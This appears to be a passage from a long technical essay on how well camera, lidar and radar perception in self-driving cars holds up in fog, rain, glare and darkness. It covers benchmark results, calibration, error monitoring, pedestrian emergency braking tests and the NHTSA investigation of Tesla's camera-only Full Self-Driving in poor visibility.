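The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks. Mcity, the University of Michigan facility that hosted some of these tests, quotes Liu as saying that the test vehicles were real and the traffic around them was virtual. A camera can't film a virtual car, so the track tests mainly tested how the car responded to traffic, not whether it could detect that traffic.

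### Generated images

To test perception in simulation, engineers can add fog to clear photographs, render whole scenes with graphics software, or use a generative model such as the one behind CNS-Bench. They then have to assume that a network fails on the artificial images as often as on real ones, and for the same reasons. If that assumption is wrong, they can lose some time on failures that occur only on artificial images, or miss failures that occur only on real ones.

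The evidence so far is not encouraging. Dünkel and colleagues' generated weather was easier for a ResNet-50 than real bad weather, and Taori and colleagues found that performance on artificially corrupted images poorly predicted performance on new photographs. Both studies used photographs of objects, so they don't show how well tests on simulated streets predict what a car's detector will miss on real ones.

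Testing on more artificial images can't correct a mismatch between artificial and real conditions. If a network misses 1 in 20,000 pedestrians in generated fog and 1 in 2,000 in real fog, testing it on a million generated images will give a precise estimate of the miss rate in generated fog, but the rate in real fog is ten times higher.

An engineer can check generated fog against real fog, but only roughly. A thousand real encounters in fog would almost certainly reveal a miss rate of 1 in 100, but if the rate were 1 in 2,000, there would be only a 39% chance of seeing even one miss. To confirm that the real rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs 30,000 real encounters, which the generated images were supposed to replace. Generated images are more useful for finding suspicious cases, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle through dense fog, that a team can then stage with a real camera.

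### Conditions that nobody listed

Someone has to name a condition before any of these remedies can cover it. Stratified collection requires a list of conditions to look for, importance sampling requires a test distribution that includes them, and a simulator contains only what its developers programmed. A generative model may produce something unexpected, but engineers usually specify the weather it generates.

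Random sampling from actual use is the exception, because it samples every condition at its true rate. The 3/n limit on the overall failure rate therefore covers unlisted conditions too, but it provides very little information about any one of them. A condition that accounts for one encounter in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in a million random encounters, and if it appears once, the system has been tested on it only once.

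Good–Turing estimation puts the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet seen at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If a million encounters include 50 kinds that occurred only once, the next encounter has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being of a new kind. We can't tell from this estimate what the new kinds are or whether the network can handle them.

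The estimate also assumes that someone can recognise a new kind of encounter, which medical researchers have found difficult. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which a network fails don't always match the information developers have about each image, such as the hospital or the patient's age. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about unrecorded properties of the image signal. A fleet's records might likewise include the weather and the time of day but not a film of grease on the lens.

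Automatic methods help only in part. Programs that flag unusual inputs can detect stark outliers, but the same 2026 study of chest X-rays reports that they have difficulty detecting subtle changes in how an image was taken. The study also reports that clustering images by the values inside a network may not reveal the cause of the failures, because training encourages the network to discard differences that don't affect the label, which may leave little trace of the cause in those values.

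Liu and Feng suggest two further approaches. One is to build systems that reason from ordinary situations to rare ones, as people do after less than a hundred hours of driving lessons. Such a system might well handle a condition nobody had thought of, but its developers still couldn't state a failure rate for that condition. The other is to make dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that alert a car to what is behind a parked lorry. Cars would then depend less on recognising rare situations, but those that remained would be even rarer and take more driving to measure.

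Even a complete list of subgroups goes out of date. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a new treatment or a previously unseen disease can make such a list obsolete at any time. A list of road users from 2015 would probably have omitted someone standing on an electric scooter and moving at the speed of a cyclist.

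## Road perception in fog, rain, glare and darkness

ImageNet and its degraded versions test whether a network can name what a photograph shows. A car also needs a detector to locate each road user, which is harder than classification because a distant pedestrian may cover only a few hundred of an image's two million pixels.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers judge a detector's box by its *intersection over union* (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the correct box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detection counts as correct under a test that requires an IoU of 0.5, but under one that requires 0.7, the box counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as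 missed.

*Average precision* (AP) summarises a detector's results at every confidence threshold. It is the precision (the share of boxes that are right) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of real objects found). A perfect detector scores 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over several categories. Scores from different tests aren't comparable, because some tests require much more exact boxes than others.

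AP summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a car uses only one. Becker and colleagues' person detector needed a far lower threshold on degraded images than on clear ones, so a car that keeps its clear-weather threshold in fog can miss more pedestrians than the fall in AP suggests. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover those detections, and how many false alarms it would add.

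### What each condition does to an image

Fog droplets scatter light from an object out of its path to the camera, and scatter daylight into that path. The usual model, named after Koschmieder, is

observed brightness = t × object's brightness + (1 − t) × fog's brightness, with t = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance in metres and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. The contrast between a coat and the road behind it shrinks by the factor t. Visibility is conventionally the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, or about 3/β. If visibility is 150 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 82% of her contrast, one at 50 metres keeps 37%, and one at 100 metres keeps 14%. Fog therefore does most damage to distant objects, which are also the smallest in the image.

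Rain affects an image less evenly. A drop on the lens or windscreen bends the light and blurs one patch, while the rest of the image stays sharp. That patch can be large enough to hide a distant pedestrian. Snow also changes the scene itself by covering kerbs and lane markings.

Glare hides detail because a pixel can record light only up to a maximum. When low sun saturates a group of pixels, they all get the same value, and software can't recover the lost detail. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and lowers the contrast nearby. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the bright areas but leaves the shaded ones darker and noisier.

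Camera images are noisy in darkness because light arrives as separate photons and few reach each pixel. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100. Amplifying the signal amplifies this noise too. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. For example, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second travels 17 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second.

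The laboratory experiments on people and networks suggest that darkness should be harder for a network than fog. Fog mainly lowers contrast, which the networks of 2017 and 2018 tolerated fairly well, whereas darkness causes noise and motion blur.

### Artificial and real degradation of street scenes

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to three collections of labelled images. The table shows the scores of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The PASCAL VOC score uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the other two scores are averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

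| Images | Clear (AP) | Degraded (AP) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, everyday objects | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO, everyday objects | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes, German streets | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The loss was greatest on street scenes, which contain many small objects. Hybrid Task Cascade, the most accurate detector tested on COCO, lost about as many points as Faster R-CNN, falling from 50.6 to 32.7.

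The number of pixels a corruption changes, and how much it changes them, poorly predicts the harm it does. Fog changes nearly every pixel but preserves local structure, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels but severely impairs detection.

The same study also used real photographs from BDD100K. A detector trained on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Many of the images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, so the small drop in rain is weak evidence that the detector copes with rainfall. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

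Adding repainted copies of the training images, as in the work on texture and shape, raised the score in the densest simulated fog from 18.7 to 26.2. It helped much less on real photographs, where the score rose from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. The researchers take these results as evidence that robustness to artificial corruption carries over to real weather. Scores did rise in both settings, but the 7.5-point gain in simulated fog is a poor guide to the size of the gain on a real road.

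### Four real conditions in Switzerland

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) built the *ACDC* dataset from drives around Switzerland. They selected 4,006 images, about 1,000 each from fog, night, rain and snow, using only stretches where the condition was intense. The task is *semantic segmentation*, in which a network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or car. The score is mIoU, the average over the classes of the IoU between the pixels the network assigns to a class and the correct ones.

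The table compares networks trained on Cityscapes, which consists of daytime images in good weather, with the same designs trained on 1,600 ACDC images.

| Network and training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| RefineNet, ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
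| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet trained on Cityscapes scores 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC. Training on ACDC recovers 40 of the 45 lost points, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar images rather than from information missing in the images. Some of the unfamiliarity is unrelated to weather, because ACDC was also recorded with a different camera and in a different country.

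HRNet is also a counterexample to the third premise, that a higher average means better performance in new conditions. It was the best of the four networks trained on ACDC, but the second worst of the five trained only on Cityscapes. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that it had fitted Cityscapes too closely. When they trained it on both, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so learning to handle bad weather did not reduce its accuracy in good weather.

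Night was the hardest condition for every network in the table, but not for every class. The researchers trained separate copies of another network, DeepLabv3+, for each condition. The fog copy scored 68.7 overall in fog, while the night copy scored 59.2 at night. On people alone, however, the fog copy scored 53.5, against 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow for the copies trained on those conditions. The researchers think this is because distant pedestrians are small and fog takes away their contrast. An engineer who ranked the conditions by average score would miss that fog was the worst of the four for pedestrians.

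Labelling images of bad weather is slow. Each ACDC image took 3.3 hours to annotate. Several methods instead adapt a network to unlabelled images of the new condition. The best of eight such methods raised one network's score from 38.0 to 45.7, slightly below the 47.1 that the same design reached after training on 100 labelled ACDC images.

### What lidar and radar add

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to measure the distance to each point the pulses hit. Radar does the same with radio waves. Both emit their own signals, so they work in the dark.

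Fog is much worse for lidar than for radar. If visibility is 50 metres, only about 0.25% of a laser pulse's light gets through the fog on the round trip to an object 50 metres away, and droplets near the sensor add echoes. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass with little scattering. But radar produces a coarser picture. With an angular resolution of 1 degree, it can't separate two objects 100 metres away that are less than about 1.7 metres apart, such as a pedestrian and the parked van beside her.

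Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) simulated weather for camera and lidar together and tested 24 detectors that predict 3D boxes around objects, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. The table gives mAP for three of the detectors on nuScenes-C, a degraded version of the large driving dataset nuScenes, averaged over five severity levels.

| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
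|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |

The detector that used both lidar and cameras did best in every condition. On KITTI-C, which is made from an older dataset, the result was the opposite. In fog, the AP for cars fell from 84.4 to 79.5 for PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar, and from 85.9 to 44.6 for Focals Conv, which adds a camera. Dong and colleagues explain that poor images can make a fusion detector less accurate than it would be without them. They suspect that detectors trained on nuScenes cope better because that dataset includes some bad weather, such as rain.

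The evidence on glare is limited. BEVFormer's score did not drop in the simulated sunlight, while the score of another camera detector, FCOS3D, fell from 23.9 to 17.2. ACDC has no glare category to check these results against.

### Combining sensors in real fog

In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) tested sensor fusion in real weather. They drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in winter with cameras, lidars and a radar, and labelled about 1,000 images from dense fog (visibility below 100 metres). They trained their detectors only on clear-weather data, from both day and night. The table gives AP for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels.

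| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Late fusion | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| AVOD-FPN (camera and lidar) | 58.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 51.9 |
| Entropy-steered fusion | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The late-fusion detector processes each sensor's data separately and combines the results just before drawing boxes. In clear weather it beats the camera alone, but in dense fog it is 10 points worse. It learned in clear weather that a car visible to the camera also appears in the lidar data, which is often untrue in fog.

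Bijelic and colleagues' own design exchanges information between the sensors at several stages. It divides each sensor's image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and calculates their *entropy*, a measure of how varied the values are. A patch of uniform grey fog has low entropy, and a patch with a car in it has more. The network converts the entropy into a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensor data by it. During training the researchers also switched off sensors at random so the network couldn't rely on any one of them. This design lost only 4 points in dense fog, even though it had never trained on fog. But a patch of random noise also has high entropy, even though it contains nothing useful, so the good result in fog doesn't guarantee a good one with a noisy sensor.

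### Why sensor failures coincide

Weather makes different sensors fail at the same time, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they miss the same pedestrian. Engineers sometimes justify a second sensor with this calculation. If each of two sensors misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, it gives one shared miss in a million encounters, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

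Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 50% in fog, and 0.1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. Each sensor's average miss rate is about 0.15%, and multiplying the two averages gives an estimate that both will miss the same pedestrian once in 445,000 encounters. But in fog, both miss the same pedestrian in 25% of encounters, even if their failures are unrelated apart from the weather. Across all weather, both therefore miss the same pedestrian about once in 4,000 encounters, more than 100 times as often as estimated.

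The remedy is to combine sensors with different weaknesses. Darkness impairs cameras but hardly affects lidar, and fog impairs both but hardly affects radar. A car that relies on cameras alone, as Teslas have done since the company dropped radar, has no other kind of sensor to fall back on.

### Where simulated and real fog disagree

Two studies support opposite choices of sensor for driving in fog. In KITTI-C's simulated fog, the best lidar detector lost 5 points, while both detectors that combined camera and lidar lost about 40. When Bijelic and colleagues tested detectors in real dense fog, the lidar detector lost 32 points and the camera detector lost none.

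The results disagree partly because the tests differ. KITTI-C requires three-dimensional boxes, which are hard to judge from a degraded image, while Bijelic and colleagues' detectors work in the two-dimensional camera image. The camera's steady score in real fog also partly overstates how well it copes with fog. Bijelic and colleagues point out that scores can rise in bad weather because the scenes are simpler, with fewer cars hiding each other, which is why radar detection improved in fog.

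Simulated fog may also differ from real fog. The densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, a common test set made with the Koschmieder formula, has β = 0.02, or about 150 metres of visibility, which is still light fog by Bijelic and colleagues' definition. The simulation also spreads the fog evenly, while they found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly. Dong and colleagues report that detectors' results in their simulated weather were consistent with results in real weather, so simulation may still be useful for comparing detectors.

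Driving data from real fog is hard to collect in quantity. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical driving in North America. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that Foggy Driving, one of the test sets recorded in real fog, contains 101 images.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The drop has shrunk most for detectors that combine lidar and cameras. BEVFusion lost an average of 6.6 points in the four simulated weather conditions of nuScenes-C. A light version of the detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) lost less than 3 points, starting from a slightly higher score on clear data. Across all the corruptions, the loss fell less, from 7.4 points to 6.7.

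Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a bigger improvement in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. Their detector, built on a large segmentation model trained on 11 million images, scored 86.7 AP for cars in simulated fog and snow on KITTI-C, against 62.6 for an earlier detector. But they first trained the image part of the system to restore pictures damaged by the benchmark's own types of corruption. Like the high scores in the retraining experiments with noise, this result is therefore evidence only about types of distortion used in training.

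Progress on real images is harder to see. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports 75.07 mIoU on ACDC after training with ACDC labels, almost the same as HRNet's 75.0 in 2021, and night is still the hardest condition. LiDSeg is designed for efficiency, though, so it may not be the most accurate model available. Web-scale training seems to help networks that have no labelled bad-weather images to learn from. *ICM* (2026) reports that replacing an older network with DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, substantially improved adaptation from Cityscapes to ACDC, and that its own method beat the previous best by more than 1.9 points.

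Detectors trained only on clear days remain vulnerable to bad weather and darkness. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested several such detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness without adapting them. DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored lowest on the study's robustness index. The YOLO detectors' confidence scores most closely matched how often they were right.

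### Emergency braking for pedestrians

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking, now common on ordinary cars, has to detect a person and brake without the driver's help. Testing it therefore shows directly whether a car stops in time, which benchmarks don't measure.

AAA, the American motoring association, has tested such systems on a closed course with a robotic adult dummy that crosses in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. Carrier Management (2025) reports that at night the cars avoided none of the collisions in 2019 and 60% of them in 2025. This is a large improvement, but at a low speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph needs more than three times the distance to brake. It therefore has to detect the pedestrian from much further away, when the pedestrian is less brightly lit by the headlights and covers fewer pixels.

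Crash records are less favourable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27%. But Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) describes the effect on dark roads as negligible, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The crash records come from older cars than those in AAA's latest tests, so the two don't necessarily conflict. If the newer systems work as well on real roads as they do on the track, later crash records should show a benefit at night.

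Emergency braking matters most when the driver hasn't already braked. Its negligible benefit in the dark therefore suggests that the systems failed in much the same situations as the drivers did.

Reflective clothing helps people see pedestrians but can make them harder for automatic braking systems to detect. Kidd and Spivey (2025) examined this for IIHS in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. The test cars were 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, according to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*. A dummy crossed in front of the cars as they travelled at 25 mph. It wore white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, or a highly reflective jacket with black trousers. The crossing had no road lighting or was lit to 10 or 20 lux; the US government recommends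 20 lux. Two of the three cars hit the dummy in most of the runs, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*.

In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025), IIHS president David Harkey said that some carmakers need to adjust their systems. AAA's 2025 results were just as uneven. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effects of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The cause is uncertain. Bright strips on a dark body may look unlike the pedestrians in the training images, or the reflection may saturate the camera's pixels. In either case, a roadworker who is plainly visible to a human driver can be a rare and degraded input for the network.

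### The American braking rule

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted FMVSS 127, a standard that requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that also responds to pedestrians. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the system must apply the brakes at any forward speed above 6.2 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. The standard's pedestrian tests include darkness, so a system that works only in daylight can't comply.

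The standard may not take effect in this form. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has asked a federal court to review it. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* in April 2026 that carmakers had until 1 September 2029 to comply, but that litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left them unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would apply.

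### How people manage in the same conditions

A detector's losses in fog and darkness look less severe when compared with real drivers instead of a perfect one. More than half of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, although people drive less then. If a quarter of all miles were driven at night, even a share of exactly half would mean three times as many fatal pedestrian crashes per mile as in daylight. Drivers' eyesight doesn't explain all of the difference, since more drivers are drunk or tired at night. But fewer pedestrians are out, so the risk per encounter may rise by more than the risk per mile.

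The laboratory experiments come closest to a matched comparison between people and networks. People also lost a lot of accuracy in noise, but less than the networks did. No such comparison exists for ACDC or for Bijelic and colleagues' recordings, because neither includes human scores. Scoring people against ACDC's labels would also be unfair to them, because its annotators used clear-weather photographs and video to label areas they couldn't identify in the degraded image. A person who saw only the degraded image would mislabel some of those areas.

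For fog, we can calculate the maximum safe speed from detection distance, reaction time and braking. In visibility of 50 metres, a driver sees a dark object 50 metres away at best. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, she can stop within that distance from about 38 mph. Drivers who go faster are relying on the road being empty. A machine that detected the object at the same distance and reacted in half a second could stop from about 48 mph. If it detected the object only at 30 metres, its limit would be about 36 mph, lower than the human driver's despite its faster reaction.

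## Whether a system can tell that its perception is degraded

A car that can detect objects only 30 metres ahead can still drive safely in fog if it recognises the problem and slows down. The fifth premise is that something catches the remaining errors before they do harm. For that to happen, the system has to detect that its perception has become unreliable, and the car or its driver has to respond in time. The most readily available warning sign is the network's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer.

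### Calibration

A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the labels it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort a network's answers into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin × |accuracy − average confidence|).

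Suppose a network labels 1,000 foggy images. It assigns about 95% confidence to 600 of the labels, and 480 of those (80%) are right. It assigns about 70% confidence to the other 400, and 180 of those (45%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19. The network is *overconfident*, because its average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 66%.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for catching errors. If the same network gave every answer a confidence of 66%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

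### Error against coverage

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and the *selective error* is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the selective error if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, as they did for Cireşan and colleagues' committee of networks on traffic signs. The table gives an invented example, in per cent.

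| Confidence required | Coverage, clear | Error, clear | Coverage, fog | Error, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.0 | 100 | 40 |
| 80% | 90 | 2.0 | 70 | 25 |
| 95% | 80 | 0.5 | 50 | 15 |

An engineer who wants an error rate of at most 0.5% and has only clear test images would set the confidence threshold at 95%. In fog, the same threshold gives an error rate of 15%, thirty times as high, and the system abstains on half the images. Confidence is still informative in fog, since applying the threshold lowers the error rate from 40% to 15%, but the error rate measured in clear weather no longer applies.

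### Confidence as images get worse

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether a network's confidence falls as much as its accuracy when images deteriorate. They trained networks on clean images and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on test images with artificial corruptions at five severities. Calibration got worse with severity under every method. Confidence fell, but accuracy fell faster, so the networks became increasingly overconfident.

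One of the methods was *temperature scaling*, a common correction for overconfidence. It divides a network's totals for each category by a constant before the softmax step. If two categories have totals of 4 and 2, the network gives the first a probability of 88%, and dividing by 2 lowers this to 73% without changing the order of the categories. Engineers choose the constant using images like those used in training. Ovadia and colleagues found that the correction worked well on ordinary test images but lost much of its benefit on heavily corrupted ones, so good calibration in clear weather is weak evidence that a network will be well calibrated in fog.

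Ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks, did best. If three of five networks give "bottle" a 90% probability and the other two give "dog" 90%, the ensemble's confidence in "bottle" is only about 55%. About five networks gave most of the benefit. But averaging lowers confidence only when the networks disagree, and Geirhos and colleagues found that most networks fail on largely the same images.

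*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that larger, newer models such as ConvNeXt and EVA tend to be underconfident on ordinary images but are better calibrated under shift than older networks. These results may be connected, because a model whose confidence starts below its accuracy can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident. Corrections such as temperature scaling fixed the underconfidence on ordinary images, but under severe shifts they became less reliable and sometimes made calibration worse. A developer who tunes a modern model's confidence on clear images could therefore remove underconfidence that would have been useful in fog.

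Even well-calibrated confidence isn't enough for a road detector, because it applies only to the boxes the detector reports. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box and so no low score to act on. With a confidence threshold in place, an empty road and a camera blinded by the sun can both produce no boxes. A car therefore also needs some way to judge the whole image or the state of the camera.

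### Detecting unfamiliar images

One approach is to add a program that flags out-of-distribution images. Some of these programs flag an image when the classifier's confidence is low. Others do so when the values inside the network are far from those that the training images produced.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue against both in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs learns whichever features distinguish them. A photograph of an aeroplane may have one of these features, and the network will then confidently label it a cat or a dog. The network can also be uncertain about a familiar kind of image, such as a picture of an ordinary dog that looks rather like a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues find that larger models and more training data don't remove the problem, because the classifier's training never required it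 to recognise what lies outside its categories.

This criticism applies most directly to objects of an unknown kind. Fog causes a different difficulty, because a familiar kind of image can still be unreliable. If a network was trained on thousands of foggy images, a program that looks for unfamiliar input may not flag dense fog, even when the fog hides a pedestrian. The same program might needlessly flag a lorry in an unusual colour. Mild changes are probably the hardest to detect, and such programs struggled with subtle ones in chest X-rays.

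An engineer can instead train a monitor on the conditions that matter, using images labelled "glare", "fog" or "dirty lens". The monitor needs enough examples of each condition, and it can miss conditions left out of its training data. It also needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful, because degraded conditions are rare. Suppose fog makes up 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving. A monitor that detects 95% of the foggy minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the clear ones would produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

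### Retinal screening in Thailand

A medical system that did recognise bad images shows what abstaining can cost. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, followed a Google network into 11 clinics in Thailand. The network examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In earlier tests, it had detected cases that needed referral with sensitivity and specificity above 90%, about as well as specialists. (Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it finds, and specificity the share of healthy ones it clears.)

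The developers set a high standard for image quality to reduce the risk of misdiagnosis. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms that they couldn't darken, while seeing many other patients. They were frustrated when the system rejected photographs that they thought were good enough to show a healthy eye. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work.

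In selective prediction terms, coverage was 79%. The earlier accuracy figures didn't account for rejected images, and nobody could have predicted the rejection rate from them, because it depended on the lighting in the clinics. A looser standard would have sent fewer patients away, at the risk of more wrong diagnoses. Instead, the researchers had an eye specialist review each rejected image and the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral.

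A clinic can send the patient somewhere safe, but a car at motorway speed can't do without a view of the road, so it has to slow down, stop or hand control to a driver. Each of these is risky in fog, where a following driver may not see a stopped car in time.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It detects the road with cameras alone. Since 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating how it behaves when visibility is poor.

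NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

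On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In 2024, NHTSA suspected that FSD failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, narrows the suspected problem to a failure of FSD's *degradation detection*, the function that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

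Tesla introduced this degradation detection system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the crash report cited by NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the system the next day.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD missed the impairment or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Missing the impairment and missing the vehicle could easily have a common cause, since a monitor that relies on the same cameras as the detector can be misled by the same glare.

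A late warning does little to help even an attentive driver. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes nearly five seconds and about 64 metres to stop after the alert, and a driver who has been looking at a phone needs longer.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes itself and told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed. Tesla didn't claim that the update would have prevented those three, and its analysis implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis (2026), it said it was concerned about the system both as first deployed and as later updated. It didn't yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may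 be related.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Seven of the nine were reported under the national scheme that requires manufacturers to report such crashes, and NHTSA lists the other two as manufacturer reports. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no direct complaints to the agency, so the total depends on what Tesla finds and reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), from a separate audit, describes numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

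### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given for dropping radar. He said Tesla's vision system had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network make sense as the general solution.

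The first argument has some merit. Many automotive radars measure height poorly, so they can mistake a bridge over the road for an obstacle on it. If the camera shows a clear road and the radar detects an object, the software has to choose between the two readings, and a wrong choice means either braking for nothing or hitting something. In Bijelic and colleagues' tests in dense fog, the late-fusion detector, which combined the camera with other sensors, was less accurate than the camera alone. But their entropy-steered design was more accurate than the camera alone in the same conditions, so extra sensors don't necessarily add error. Its advantage was only 3 points, which is weak evidence of a large benefit from radar.

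Disagreement between sensors can also help detect degradation. If radar detects a solid object 60 metres ahead and the camera image is an even grey, the camera may be failing. A car with only cameras has to detect degradation from the images themselves. It can compare overlapping cameras, but the same fog or dust will often affect them all. Radar is therefore useful for detecting degradation even if it doesn't improve object detection on a clear day.

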